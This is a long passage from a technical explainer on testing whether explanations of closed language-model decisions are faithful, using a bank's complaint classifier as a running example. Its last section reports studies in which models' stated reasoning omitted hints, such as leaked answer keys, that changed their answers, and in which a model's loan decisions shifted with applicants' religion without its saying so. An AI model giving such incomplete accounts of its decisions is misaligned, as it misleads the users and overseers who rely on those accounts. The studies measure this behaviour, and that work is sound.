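The 9.5% is the average cost for GPT-4o when the small models run on the user's own machine and count as free. With the best stand-in available through a paid API, the average rises to about 12.6%. On the exam questions the cost is 18% even with free stand-ins, probably because the models disagree more often there and more questions go back to GPT-4o. The screening is also expensive, since it can take 50 explanations from the closed model at 1,000 queries each. That would cost $920 at the 1.84 cents per call calculated earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, which makes sense for a bank that explains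 thousands of messages but not for one that explains only a few disputed ones.

### Why the two results differ

Chlenski and colleagues compare the scores themselves, while Liu and colleagues compare the labels that the scores predict. The bank's message shows how far these can come apart. The closed model's probabilities of "complaint" are the ones used earlier, and the stand-in's are invented for the illustration:

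| Phrases kept | Closed model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| "charged twice" only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "nobody has answered" only | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A straight-line fit to the closed model gives each phrase a weight of 0.31. The same fit to the stand-in gives "charged twice" 0.16 and "nobody has answered" 0.51. If the bank counts any predicted value above 0.5 as "complaint", both fits predict the closed model's label correctly for all four versions. The stand-in would therefore pass with 100% fidelity, but the bank would use it to tell the customer that the unanswered emails mattered about three times as much as the double charge.

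Predicting labels can also be easy. If random deletions leave the label unchanged in 85% of the copies, an explanation that gives every word a score of zero and always predicts the original label has a fidelity of 85%. A user should calculate this baseline before judging whether a fidelity of 89% is high.

The results also depend on which models and inputs are included. The main figures in *Surrogate Fidelity* cover every prompt and every pair of models, including a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen that agrees with almost no other model. Liu and colleagues discard stand-ins that fail and inputs on which the labels differ. On high-school chemistry questions, Qwen 2.5-7B's explanations predicted GPT-4o's labels 58.6% of the time before that filter and 73.4% after it, compared with 80.4% for GPT-4o's own explanations. Selection does not explain the whole difference between the two studies, however.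 When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the prompts that both models answered correctly, attribution fidelity rose only from 0.451 to 0.586.

Finally, the two figures are on different scales. One is a ratio to an imperfect explanation, and the other is a squared correlation, which looks lower than the plain correlation that many papers report. An r² of 0.451 is a correlation of 0.67. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) found a correlation of 0.94, or an r² of 0.88, between the sentence scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 70-billion-parameter one. That r² is still far above the 0.45 that *Surrogate Fidelity* found between Llama-3.1-8B and its larger relatives. A likely reason is that *AttriBoT* used questions whose answers depend on a few sentences among many irrelevant ones, similar to the prompts on which Qwen explained GPT-4o well.

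The screened method is convincing for the uses its developers tested. They removed the least important examples from GPT-4o's prompts as long as its performance stayed above 90% of the original. With the stand-in's scores, they could shorten the prompts 91.3% as much as with GPT-4o's own. The stand-in's scores also helped them find and delete bad examples they had planted, which restored accuracy on film reviews to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's scores and 87.1% using random deletion. An engineer can immediately test whether a shortened prompt still works, but a customer who receives an explanation has no such way to check it.

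### Letting an open model score the closed model's answer

*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once, to collect its answer. It then gives an open model versions of the prompt with parts removed and measures the probability the open model assigns to that answer each time. A linear fit turns the results into scores, as in LIME. But RoPE-LIME measures each version's closeness to the original prompt with the open model's internal vectors, in a form that depends little on how deletions shift the remaining words. Because the open model supplies exact probabilities, the method avoids the noise of regenerating text.

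For the bank, this means giving Qwen the customer's message and the label "complaint" and finding which words raise the probability Qwen assigns to that label. The resulting explanation would look sensible even if the closed model had chosen the label for a different reason.

The published tests cannot detect that failure, because they compare the scores with human judgements. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words in each and measured how often a marked word outscored an unmarked one. RoPE-LIME with Qwen-8B scored 0.563, and gSMILE, the text-only method described earlier, scored 0.431 with GPT-4o-mini. Random scores would give 0.5, so even the better result is weak. On questions where annotators had marked the supporting sentences, RoPE-LIME beat leave-one-out at every length, for example by 0.653 to 0.466 with four or five sentences. However,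 it used the sampling settings that had worked best on those same questions.

Scoring explanations against human annotations may generally overstate how well stand-in models explain the closed one. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that their shortcuts, which include using small models, preserved agreement with human annotators better than agreement with the large model they were meant to explain. RoPE-LIME may well find words that people consider relevant, but it remains untested whether those words influenced GPT-4o-mini.

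### Training a readable imitation

ProtoSurE, which Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) introduced in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, learns from the closed model's labels. It splits a text into sentences, turns each into a vector h_i, and compares it with a set of learned *prototypes* p_j, each of which it displays as the most similar sentence from the training data. The score for label k is

score_k = Σ_i Σ_j w_kj × cos(h_i, p_j)

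where w_kj is the weight that prototype j carries for label k. In the paper's example, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.87 to the positive score. The user can trace every step of the imitation's decision.

On hotel reviews, training on 128 examples was enough to match Llama-3.1-8B's labels 96.5% of the time. Agreement averaged 89.6% across four open models and four datasets, with a low of 70.2% for one combination. The main experiments also used word-relevance scores calculated from the target's gradients, which an API customer cannot obtain, but leaving these scores out lowered agreement by less than one percentage point.

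Copying a language model's labels does not establish that the imitation's reasons are faithful explanations of the model, as the comparison of predictions and attributions showed. Wei and colleagues argue that copying the model's behaviour is enough, but they also tested whether removing the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest lowers the model's probability for its label. On hotel reviews, the score was 0.141 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.005 for GPT-4o-mini, the only closed model they tried. ProtoSurE still did slightly better than the alternatives on GPT-4o-mini, but a score that close to zero means that removing its top sentences hardly changed the label's probability. Hotel reviews often make the same point several times, which may be part of the reason.

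ProtoSurE would not help with the customer's message, which is a single sentence. It might suit long letters better, or show the bank what kinds of complaint its classifier recognises overall.

The energy-based method for written answers described earlier also learns to imitate a closed model. Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational attribution rather than causal modelling, and say it can provide evidence of *potential* causes. A bank could likewise treat an explanation from any imitation model as a hypothesis to test on the real model.

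### Checks before relying on a stand-in

The bank should first write down the claim it wants to make and test the stand-in on that claim, because a stand-in that reliably finds the most important sentence may be useless for scoring words. The bank should also run the stand-in with the same prompt, label order and units as the live system.

If the API returns log-probabilities, the bank can send a few hundred unedited messages to the closed model and each candidate open model, then keep the candidate whose log-odds best track the closed model's. It can then divide each of 50 messages into five phrases and remove one phrase at a time, which takes 300 calls to the closed model, including one for each unedited message. From the results, the bank can calculate attribution fidelity and count how often the two models have the same top phrase. With 50 messages, an observed match rate of 82% would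 have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and narrowing that to 5 would take about 230 messages.

The bank should compare the match rate with simple baselines and with how well the closed model agrees with itself when some calls are repeated. With five phrases, guessing would find the top one 20% of the time, and a crude rule, such as choosing the phrase with the most words typical of complaints, might do much better. The bank should also report results separately for each label, for the messages on which the models disagree, and for those that its staff think the closed model got wrong. If a label is missing from the returned tokens, the bank should count the case as missing instead of inserting a guess. On BoolQ, inserting an extreme value cut the measured attribution fidelity between open and closed models from 0.404 to 0.165.

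Many of the closed models for which a stand-in would be most useful don't provide log-probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude Claude and GPT-5 for that reason, so their results don't apply directly to those models. Their method also read each answer without any reasoning before it. When the closed model returns only text, the bank can find the smallest deletion that changes the stand-in's label, then try the same deletion on the closed model. Testing 50 messages, with ten calls for each of the two versions of a message, costs about $18 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. The share of deletions that also change the closed model's label shows how often the stand-in's counterfactuals would have been true of the closed model.

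Even a stand-in that passes is safest used to suggest sentences to test on the closed model. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel use a small model to shortlist sentences and the large one to rescore them. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama as the small model, a shortlist of ten included 85% of the large model's most influential sentences. The redundancy check for long letters, which deletes all the low-scoring sentences together, can also reveal when the shortlist has missed influential sentences.

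These checks also go out of date. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five of the repeat runs for *Surrogate Fidelity*, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.891. The open model on the bank's computer had not changed, so a stand-in can become less accurate even if it stays the same.

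## How can faithfulness be tested from outside the model?

An explanation built from queries implies how the model will respond to messages the bank hasn't sent yet, so the bank can test the explanation by sending some of them. A test is stronger when a wrong explanation is less likely to pass it. The weakest test is to delete the highest-scoring words and see whether the label changes. Comparing the scores with the effects of new edits is stronger. The strongest test is to build a known cause into the decision and check whether the explainer finds it.

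### Deleting the highest-scoring words

The two standard measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let r be the words that an explanation selects from a message x, and m the model's probability for the label it originally chose. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness, because the model should be less sure without it. Despite the name, it has *low* sufficiency, because the model should be almost as sure with only the selected words. In the bank's example, removing both grievance phrases lowers the probability of "complaint" from 0.92 to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.62. If the two phrases alone give a probability of 0.89, sufficiency is 0.03. The bank can then say that the decision depended on something in these phrases and that the rest of the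 message was hardly necessary.

Both measures test the selected phrases together, so the bank may not be able to tell whether the decision required both phrases or only one of them mattered. Selecting the entire message would also give a perfect sufficiency of zero, so the bank has to fix the length of the selection in advance. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length that human annotators had marked in each dataset.

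Another way round the choice of length is to delete more and more words in order of their scores and average the drops. This is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ_i [ m(x) − m(x without the top i units) ]

where i runs from 1 to N, the number of units. Starting from the lowest-scoring unit instead gives the matching version of sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues deleted tokens in five steps, up to the top 50%, and repeated the test with random scores for comparison. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.058 for random scores, and a sufficiency of 0.093 against 0.330. On long articles about clinical trials, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of −0.002, no better than the −0.001 of random scores.

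For the bank's two phrases, AOPC is (0.02 + 0.62) / 2 = 0.32, whichever phrase is removed first. The methods compared earlier gave "charged twice" scores ranging from 0.02 to 0.60, but all of them would get the same AOPC of 0.32, because AOPC uses only the order of the scores.

AOPC also depends on the model as well as the explanation. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two models that simply add up four features. One gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Removing the features in the true order of importance gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, although both explanations are perfect. The second model merely relies on fewer features. To correct for this, they rescale the result:

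normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The limits are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could produce for that model and input. On one set of short reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but far below it for the second.

Trying every order to find the limits is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues also offer a search that keeps only the B most promising partial orders. It takes about B × N² calls for a text of N words, or 605 calls for eleven words when B is five. A bank with short messages can find the exact limits by storing the model's answers, because all 39.9 million orders of eleven words pass through the same 2,048 versions of the message. A message divided into five phrases has only 32 versions.

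Normalising often changed which model appeared to have more faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of explanation methods on a single model. The bank can therefore skip normalising when it chooses between LIME and Shapley values for its own classifier, but it needs the normalised figure when it compares its results with published ones or replaces the model.

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) used AOPC to test whether GPT-4o could explain the decisions of BioLinkBERT, a small classifier that judged whether 200 medical studies were methodologically rigorous. GPT-4o chose which tokens to mask, received the classifier's new probabilities, and then scored every token. SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods, had an AOPC of 0.222, and integrated gradients had 0.225. GPT-4o's AOPC was 0.025 when it saw only token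 positions and 0.029 when it also saw the tokens.

Lack of evidence doesn't explain the gap, since GPT-4o masked every token once and then tried another 100 to 300 combinations, whereas SHAP needed 86 versions of a 512-token text. When the researchers removed the tokens that GPT-4o had scored as evidence against rigour, the probability of rigour fell slightly instead of rising. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and it had to turn hundreds of results into scores without a tool for the arithmetic. The study is a good reason to let a program calculate the scores, but it is weak evidence about newer models that can run code.

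SHAP and integrated gradients did almost equally well on a deletion test, yet the correlation between their token scores was only 0.367. Because two explanations can do equally well while disagreeing about many of the words, passing the test does not show that either one's scores are right.

### Predicting the effect of new edits

A test of the scores themselves has to use their size, as the agreement check did when it added up scores to predict the effect of a joint deletion. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, average the squared error of such predictions and call the result *infidelity*. For deletions it is

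infidelity = average over R of [ Σ φ_i − (v(N) − v(N without R)) ]²

where R is a randomly chosen set of units to remove, the sum runs over the units in R, and φ_i is the score of unit i. The bank's two phrases allow three removals. If each is equally likely, the methods compare as follows, with a negative error meaning that the scores predict too small a fall:

| Score for each phrase | Error, one phrase removed | Error, both removed | Infidelity |
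|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0.02 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.112 |
| LIME with a width of 0.75: 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.30 | 0.043 |
| Shapley value: 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Best possible: 0.213 | 0.193 | −0.193 | 0.037 |

Even the best possible scores are off by 0.19 for every fall. Adding the scores causes this error, so calculating them better would not remove it. In this case, high infidelity is a useful sign that the bank should describe the combination instead.

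The table also shows how much the result depends on the choice of edits. If the bank tested only single deletions, leave-one-out would have an infidelity of exactly zero. Yeh and colleagues proved that this holds in general, and that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity when the test chooses its edits with the weights that KernelSHAP uses. Perturbation tests are therefore open to the objection that they are circular, because a method's score depends partly on whether the test changes the input in the same way the method does. The search for the limits of AOPC has the same problem, because the order that reaches the upper limit is itself an explanation and gets a normalised score of 1 by definition.

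How serious this is depends on the claim. If the bank claims only to predict what happens when someone removes certain phrases, it only needs to check the explanation on removals it didn't use for the scores. If it claims that the words mattered to the model in some broader sense, it should test with a different kind of edit. For example, it could calculate the scores by deletion and test them on messages that staff have rewritten with one grievance resolved. A method that captures only effects peculiar to deletion will do badly on this test. Rewriting reduces the overlap between method and test but doesn't eliminate it, since both still infer importance from the effect of a change.

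A local surrogate such as LIME predicts the probability of each variant, so the bank can compare those predictions with the model's answers on variants it held back from the fit. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures this *held-out* error D as the average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the model's. He then compares it with the error of a simple reference, such as always predicting the average probability:

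skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the model, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than the reference.

An average over all the variants can hide a large error at the input the surrogate is supposed to explain. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two groups of points in a plane and picked 50 points where its probability was close to 0.5. Around each he fitted a surrogate to 3,000 random variants and tested it on 4,500 others:

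| Variants tested | Share of variants | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the explained point | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| Middle distance | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| Far away | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

At the explained points, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. An error of that size would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.31 or 0.69. The average across all variants looked good because most of them lay far from those points, where the network's answers were easy to imitate.

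The imbalance carries over to text, but the sizes of these errors don't, because Burger's data had two invented features and his points sat on the decision boundary. If the bank keeps or drops each of the eleven words by coin toss, only about 3% of the versions are missing just one or two words. More than three-quarters keep only four to seven words, so the average mostly describes fragments, while the customer asked about the message as written. Instead of a single average, the bank should report the error at the original message, after one removal, after two, and so on.

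Low held-out error does not show which features mattered either. In another experiment, on census records, Burger changed how the surrogate's training variants combined their features. The held-out error stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases. Part of that was ordinary sampling variation, since a fresh sample drawn in the original way changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

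### What the scores cannot answer

People often use a score to answer a question it was not designed for, such as whether a higher income would have helped a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some methods the answers can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for a baseline. A linear method scores each feature by its own contribution whenever the model adds up separate functions of the features.

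Suppose someone uses such scores to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for instance that its output rises with income or that it falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of deciding correctly when the first or the second hypothesis is true, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. For any rule that looks only at the scores,

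specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well.

A loan model with income as its only input shows why. Suppose it gives an approval probability of 0.60 at £30,000 and 0.20 at the baseline of no income. Completeness requires the score for income to be 0.40, however the probability changes between or just beyond those two incomes. The score would be the same even if the probability fell as income rose from £30,000 to £31,000. More generally, changing a model's behaviour far from the input can give a feature any score without changing the model's behaviour near the input.

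The theorem assumes that features vary continuously and that the model belongs to a flexible class, which includes neural networks. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values, but a word that is either present or absent has only two. The theorem does not cover leave-one-out or LIME because their scores need not add up to the total. Sarpong and Commey say the result shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

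Their experiments suggest that the worst case is not rare. They used neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test of whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images.

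Although the theorem doesn't cover the bank's phrases, a similar ambiguity affects them. Three quite different classifiers would give both phrases a Shapley value of 0.31:

| Probability of "complaint" | Either phrase is enough | Effects add up | Both phrases are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both phrases kept | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One phrase kept | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Neither kept | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

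A customer may ask whether the message would still have gone to the complaints team without the remark about the double charge. It would have with the first two classifiers, but not with the third, where the complaints label would have a probability of only 0.32. The other two labels would share the remaining 0.68, so at least one of them would have 0.34 or more. The Shapley values are identical for all three classifiers, so they cannot be used to tell these outcomes apart.

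Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model to find that out. This can take many evaluations when the features are continuous. In their example, it takes about 20,000 evaluations to find out whether a model reacts to any of ten pixels with a detection rate above 90%. The bank's question takes far fewer, since it needs only the model's answer to the message without that phrase.

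### Broken sentences and remembered answers

Deletion tests and held-out predictions both rely on edited messages, so they share the validity problem described earlier. It doesn't matter if an edited message looks like nonsense to a person, as long as the model can handle it properly, because the explanation is about the model. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that unnatural text can make a language model refuse to answer. The bank should record refusals separately, because a refusal is not evidence that the deleted words supported the label.

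Unrealistic variants can be common. When Burger added random noise to five numbers in census records, 73% of the results were impossible, mostly because they contained negative capital gains or losses. Making the noise follow the correlations in the data didn't help. Drawing the variants from similar real records produced no impossible ones. In a related experiment, surrogates fitted to such records predicted the model's answers for real people with a squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.017 for surrogates fitted to LIME's default variants. The two procedures differed in other ways too, so realism may not account for the whole improvement.

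One remedy is to train the model on text with gaps, as Madsen and colleagues do, but an API customer can't. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead average over everything that could have stood in the gap. Their score for token i is

A_i = log [ p(answer | message) / Σ_t p(t | rest of message) × p(answer | message with t at i) ]

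where t runs over the whole vocabulary. Each replacement counts in proportion to how likely the model finds it in that place, so the model never sees a gap and broken sentences get little weight. The calculation needs the model's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt as well as for the answer, and Shilpika and colleagues note that these are easily available only when the model runs locally. A bank could approximate the average with a few replacements from an open model. It would still face the earlier problem that a likely replacement for "charged twice" may be another complaint.

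A simpler precaution is a control deletion, which removes an irrelevant phrase for comparison. Suppose a longer message also contains the phrase "on my way to work", and removing it lowers the probability by 0.10. If removing a grievance phrase of the same length lowers it by 0.12, little of that drop can be attributed to the grievance. Control deletions show the general effect of shortening a message, but they can't rule out that one particular deletion breaks a sentence in an especially misleading way. Replacing the phrase with its natural opposite, such as "charged once", is a better way to avoid that problem.

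Another objection is that the model may not need the evidence at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to language models that still predict a sentiment after all the words expressing it are removed, or still answer questions after the answer is removed from the text. They conclude that perturbation tests are unreliable for language models, but concede that this behaviour can itself count against an explanation. If the bank says the label depended on "charged twice" and the model gives the same label without that phrase, the bank's claim is wrong, whatever the model relied on instead.

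Memory is a bigger problem for sufficiency. If a classifier answered "complaint" with a probability of 0.88 even when the message was blank, any two words would appear sufficient. "My card" might score 0.04 on the sufficiency test, close to the 0.03 for the two grievances. The bank can detect this by sending a blank message and a few neutral ones, and by comparing its selected words with random ones.

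It can also insert contrary evidence instead of removing the original. If "My card was charged once and you answered my emails the same day" is still labeled a complaint, the model is ignoring the content or reacting to the topic, and an explanation that credits the grievances is false. If the label changes, the model does use the content. This check suits messages like the bank's, whose facts are private and can't have been stored in the model. It is less conclusive for a text about a famous company or court case, because the model may have learned the true facts and rely on them instead of the edited ones.

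### Planting the cause

These tests all judge an explanation by its consequences, because nobody knows the true reason for the decision. In a planted-cause test, the tester introduces a cause for the decision and so knows at least part of the reason for it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, ran such a test on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial and made 24 copies with one flaw each, by adding a term to the output:

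f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

Here f is the original model's log-odds and δ is the flaw. In some copies, δ lowered the predicted log-odds for one group of patients by 1.0. In others, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added a sudden step at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times each. It was not told which had flaws, and it could only run code that sent inputs to the models and received their predictions.

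Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversals. Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model, and these accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds on patients not used in training (a mean R² of 0.976). A simpler formula designed by an analyst reached 0.959. Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, against 42 for the analyst's, so although they imitate the models well, a doctor could hardly read them as explanations. When Liu and Yang repeated the audit on two of the networks with the weights available, R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951.

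A high detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, since an explainer that lists every feature will always include the planted one. Astra reported 1,089 problems that a program could check, and 60% of them failed a check whose rules Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of those failures described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. Astra also listed more problems for models without a planted flaw than for models with one. Its ranking was more useful than the full list, because it put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

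The prompt also helped Astra by naming the three kinds of problem to look for, and a conventional script written with those kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. More importantly for the bank, the audited models were not language models. They had 25 clearly defined inputs, always gave the same answer for the same values, and cost almost nothing to query. A customer's letter has no such list of inputs, and a language model's answers can be noisy and expensive.

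The bank can still use this design, because the flaw was outside the model. It can put a small program between the explainer and the API that adds 1.0 to the log-odds of "complaint" whenever a message contains a harmless word such as "regards", so the correct explanation of that addition is known exactly. The leave-one-out score and the Shapley value for "regards", measured in log-odds, should each be 1.0 higher than without the program. Both methods pass automatically if the code is correct and the API's answers don't vary, so a test with a single word mostly checks for bugs and noise.

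Plants that involve two words also show the bank which of its methods would miss a redundant cause like the two grievances, even if the bank does not know how the model treats real grievances. Suppose the program adds 1.0 when either "regards" or "sincerely" appears, and the message contains both. Leave-one-out credits neither word with any of the 1.0, while the Shapley value gives each word 0.5. A method that looks for interactions should report that either word alone is enough.

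A cause inside the model is a more realistic test, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The bank could fine-tune a copy of its classifier on messages in which "regards" appears almost only in complaints, and then see whether the explainer finds the shortcut. It could also plant known weights. Suppose it labels practice messages as urgent with log-odds of

2 × (double charge) + 1 × (unanswered emails) + 0.5 × (closed account) − 1.5

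where each bracket is 1 if the message mentions that problem and 0 if not. An explainer that works in log-odds should then score the three problems in a ratio of 4 : 2 : 1. The bank has to make the three problems occur independently of one another and of the message's length, or the model may learn a different rule that fits the labels equally well.

The bank knows what rule the training labels followed, but the fine-tuned model may have learned a weaker version of it. Before scoring the explainer, the bank should therefore measure what the model learned, using new messages that staff write in matched pairs with and without each problem. If the measured weight of the double charge is 1.4, the explainer should also report 1.4. Because the messages are complete and natural, this measurement doesn't depend on the deletions that the explainer uses, so the circularity objection applies less to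 this test than to any other here.

Even so, a planted-cause test evaluates the explainer rather than any particular explanation. The fine-tuned copy differs from the live model, and an explainer that finds one strong shortcut may miss several weak influences. For an individual decision, the bank still has to check the explanation's claim on the customer's own message. A bank that runs the test on its own system knows that nobody has tuned the system to pass, which an outside auditor cannot assume.

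Planting the same cause at several strengths shows the weakest influence the explainer can detect. In the stroke audit, Astra caught every reversal of an effect of 0.44 or more and missed the one of 0.29. If the service returns only labels, the bank's program can imitate a weak cause by changing 5% of the "complaint" answers to "question" whenever "regards" appears. That lowers the probability of "complaint" from 0.92 to about 0.87, and detecting the difference takes roughly 700 calls for each version, or about $26 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. Unless the bank is willing to pay that for every word, it should not tell a customer that the other words had no influence.

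## Can the model's own account of its decision be trusted?

Asking the model why it chose a label takes one call and costs about two cents at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, whereas detecting one weak influence by counting labels costs about $26. The answer also reads well, as in the earlier example, "The customer reports a billing error and is frustrated by the lack of a reply."

Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking a model for its reasons may influence the decision itself. If the bank adds the request to its live prompt, it should check that the labels are still as accurate. If it asks in a later turn, the request can't affect the label, but the model is then justifying an answer it has already given.

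The bank can test such accounts with queries alone. It can insert a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the account mentions the cue. It can also check whether the account helps someone predict the model's answers to related messages.

### Inserting a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. These changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young then tested twelve newer and older open-weight models.

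Each model answered 498 four-choice exam questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The measure is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

Across 10,276 influenced answers the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it. The type of hint and the method of marking both made a large difference:

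| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase matching, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The answer appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from a leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to first place, so there was no wording to search for. For the professor hint, the phrase matcher accepted any reasoning that mentioned what the professor believed, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. The phrase matcher's rate was 97.3% and Claude's was 53.9%, which suggests that models nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave other reasons for the answer. A bank that runs this test should count only explanations that give the hint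 as a reason.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier result. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the marking was more lenient and the model may have changed. Published rates are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with the bank's own prompt.

An API customer may see only the final answer, where models acknowledge the hint much less often than in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) used a keyword search to find mentions of the hint in cases where it had influenced the model. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 answers. However, the prompt asked the models to choose an answer, not to report what had influenced them, so a short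 answer that omits the hint isn't a false explanation. The models might have acknowledged the hint more often if asked directly.

The bank could add "A colleague has already filed this as a question" to 400 messages, ask the model for the reason behind each label, and check how often the reason mentions the added sentence when the label changes. If a quarter of the labels change, the bank would have 100 cases, and a measured rate of 25% among them would have a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. Some labels change even when the message doesn't, so the bank should also rerun the unedited messages.

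It should also count accounts that blame the colleague when the cue made no difference, because a model that always blamed the colleague would get a perfect faithfulness rate. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, combine the two in one score:

G-mean = √(share of influential cues reported × share of harmless cues not blamed)

A model that reports 90% of influential cues but also blames half the harmless ones scores √(0.9 × 0.5), or 0.67.

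Mayne and colleagues object that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. If hints influence few of the classifier's answers, that is a good sign about the classifier, but it gives the bank little evidence about the classifier's explanations.

### Influences already in the text

Real applications contain details that can influence a model even though no one planted them. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for such influences using only queries. A language model read 30 applications and proposed factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, it then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the factor added or strengthened and one with it removed. The model under test decided on both versions and gave its reasoning.

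The method flags a factor if it shifts decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain and the model cites it in at most 30% of the pairs whose decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They found unreported effects of gender, ethnicity, writing style and language skills, mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points.

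In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in one case and as outweighed by good credit in the other, and never mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

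These results are good evidence of an overall effect but weaker evidence about any single account. Each version received only one response, so some decisions probably changed by chance, and in those cases religion had no influence to report. The marking was also generous because it counted dismissals as disclosure, such as when Grok 4.1 Fast called applicants' demographics "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If demographics do shift decisions, a denial misleads the applicant more than silence would.

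### Predicting the next answer

In a *counterfactual prediction test*, an observer sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to a related one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30%.

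In the bank's example, the model's account includes the billing error and the lack of reply, but not whether either would have been enough to make the message a complaint. An observer therefore can't tell how the model would label "My card was charged twice" on its own. The account "Either problem would have made this a complaint" would do better on the test, because an observer could use it to predict the labels of all four versions the bank tried earlier.

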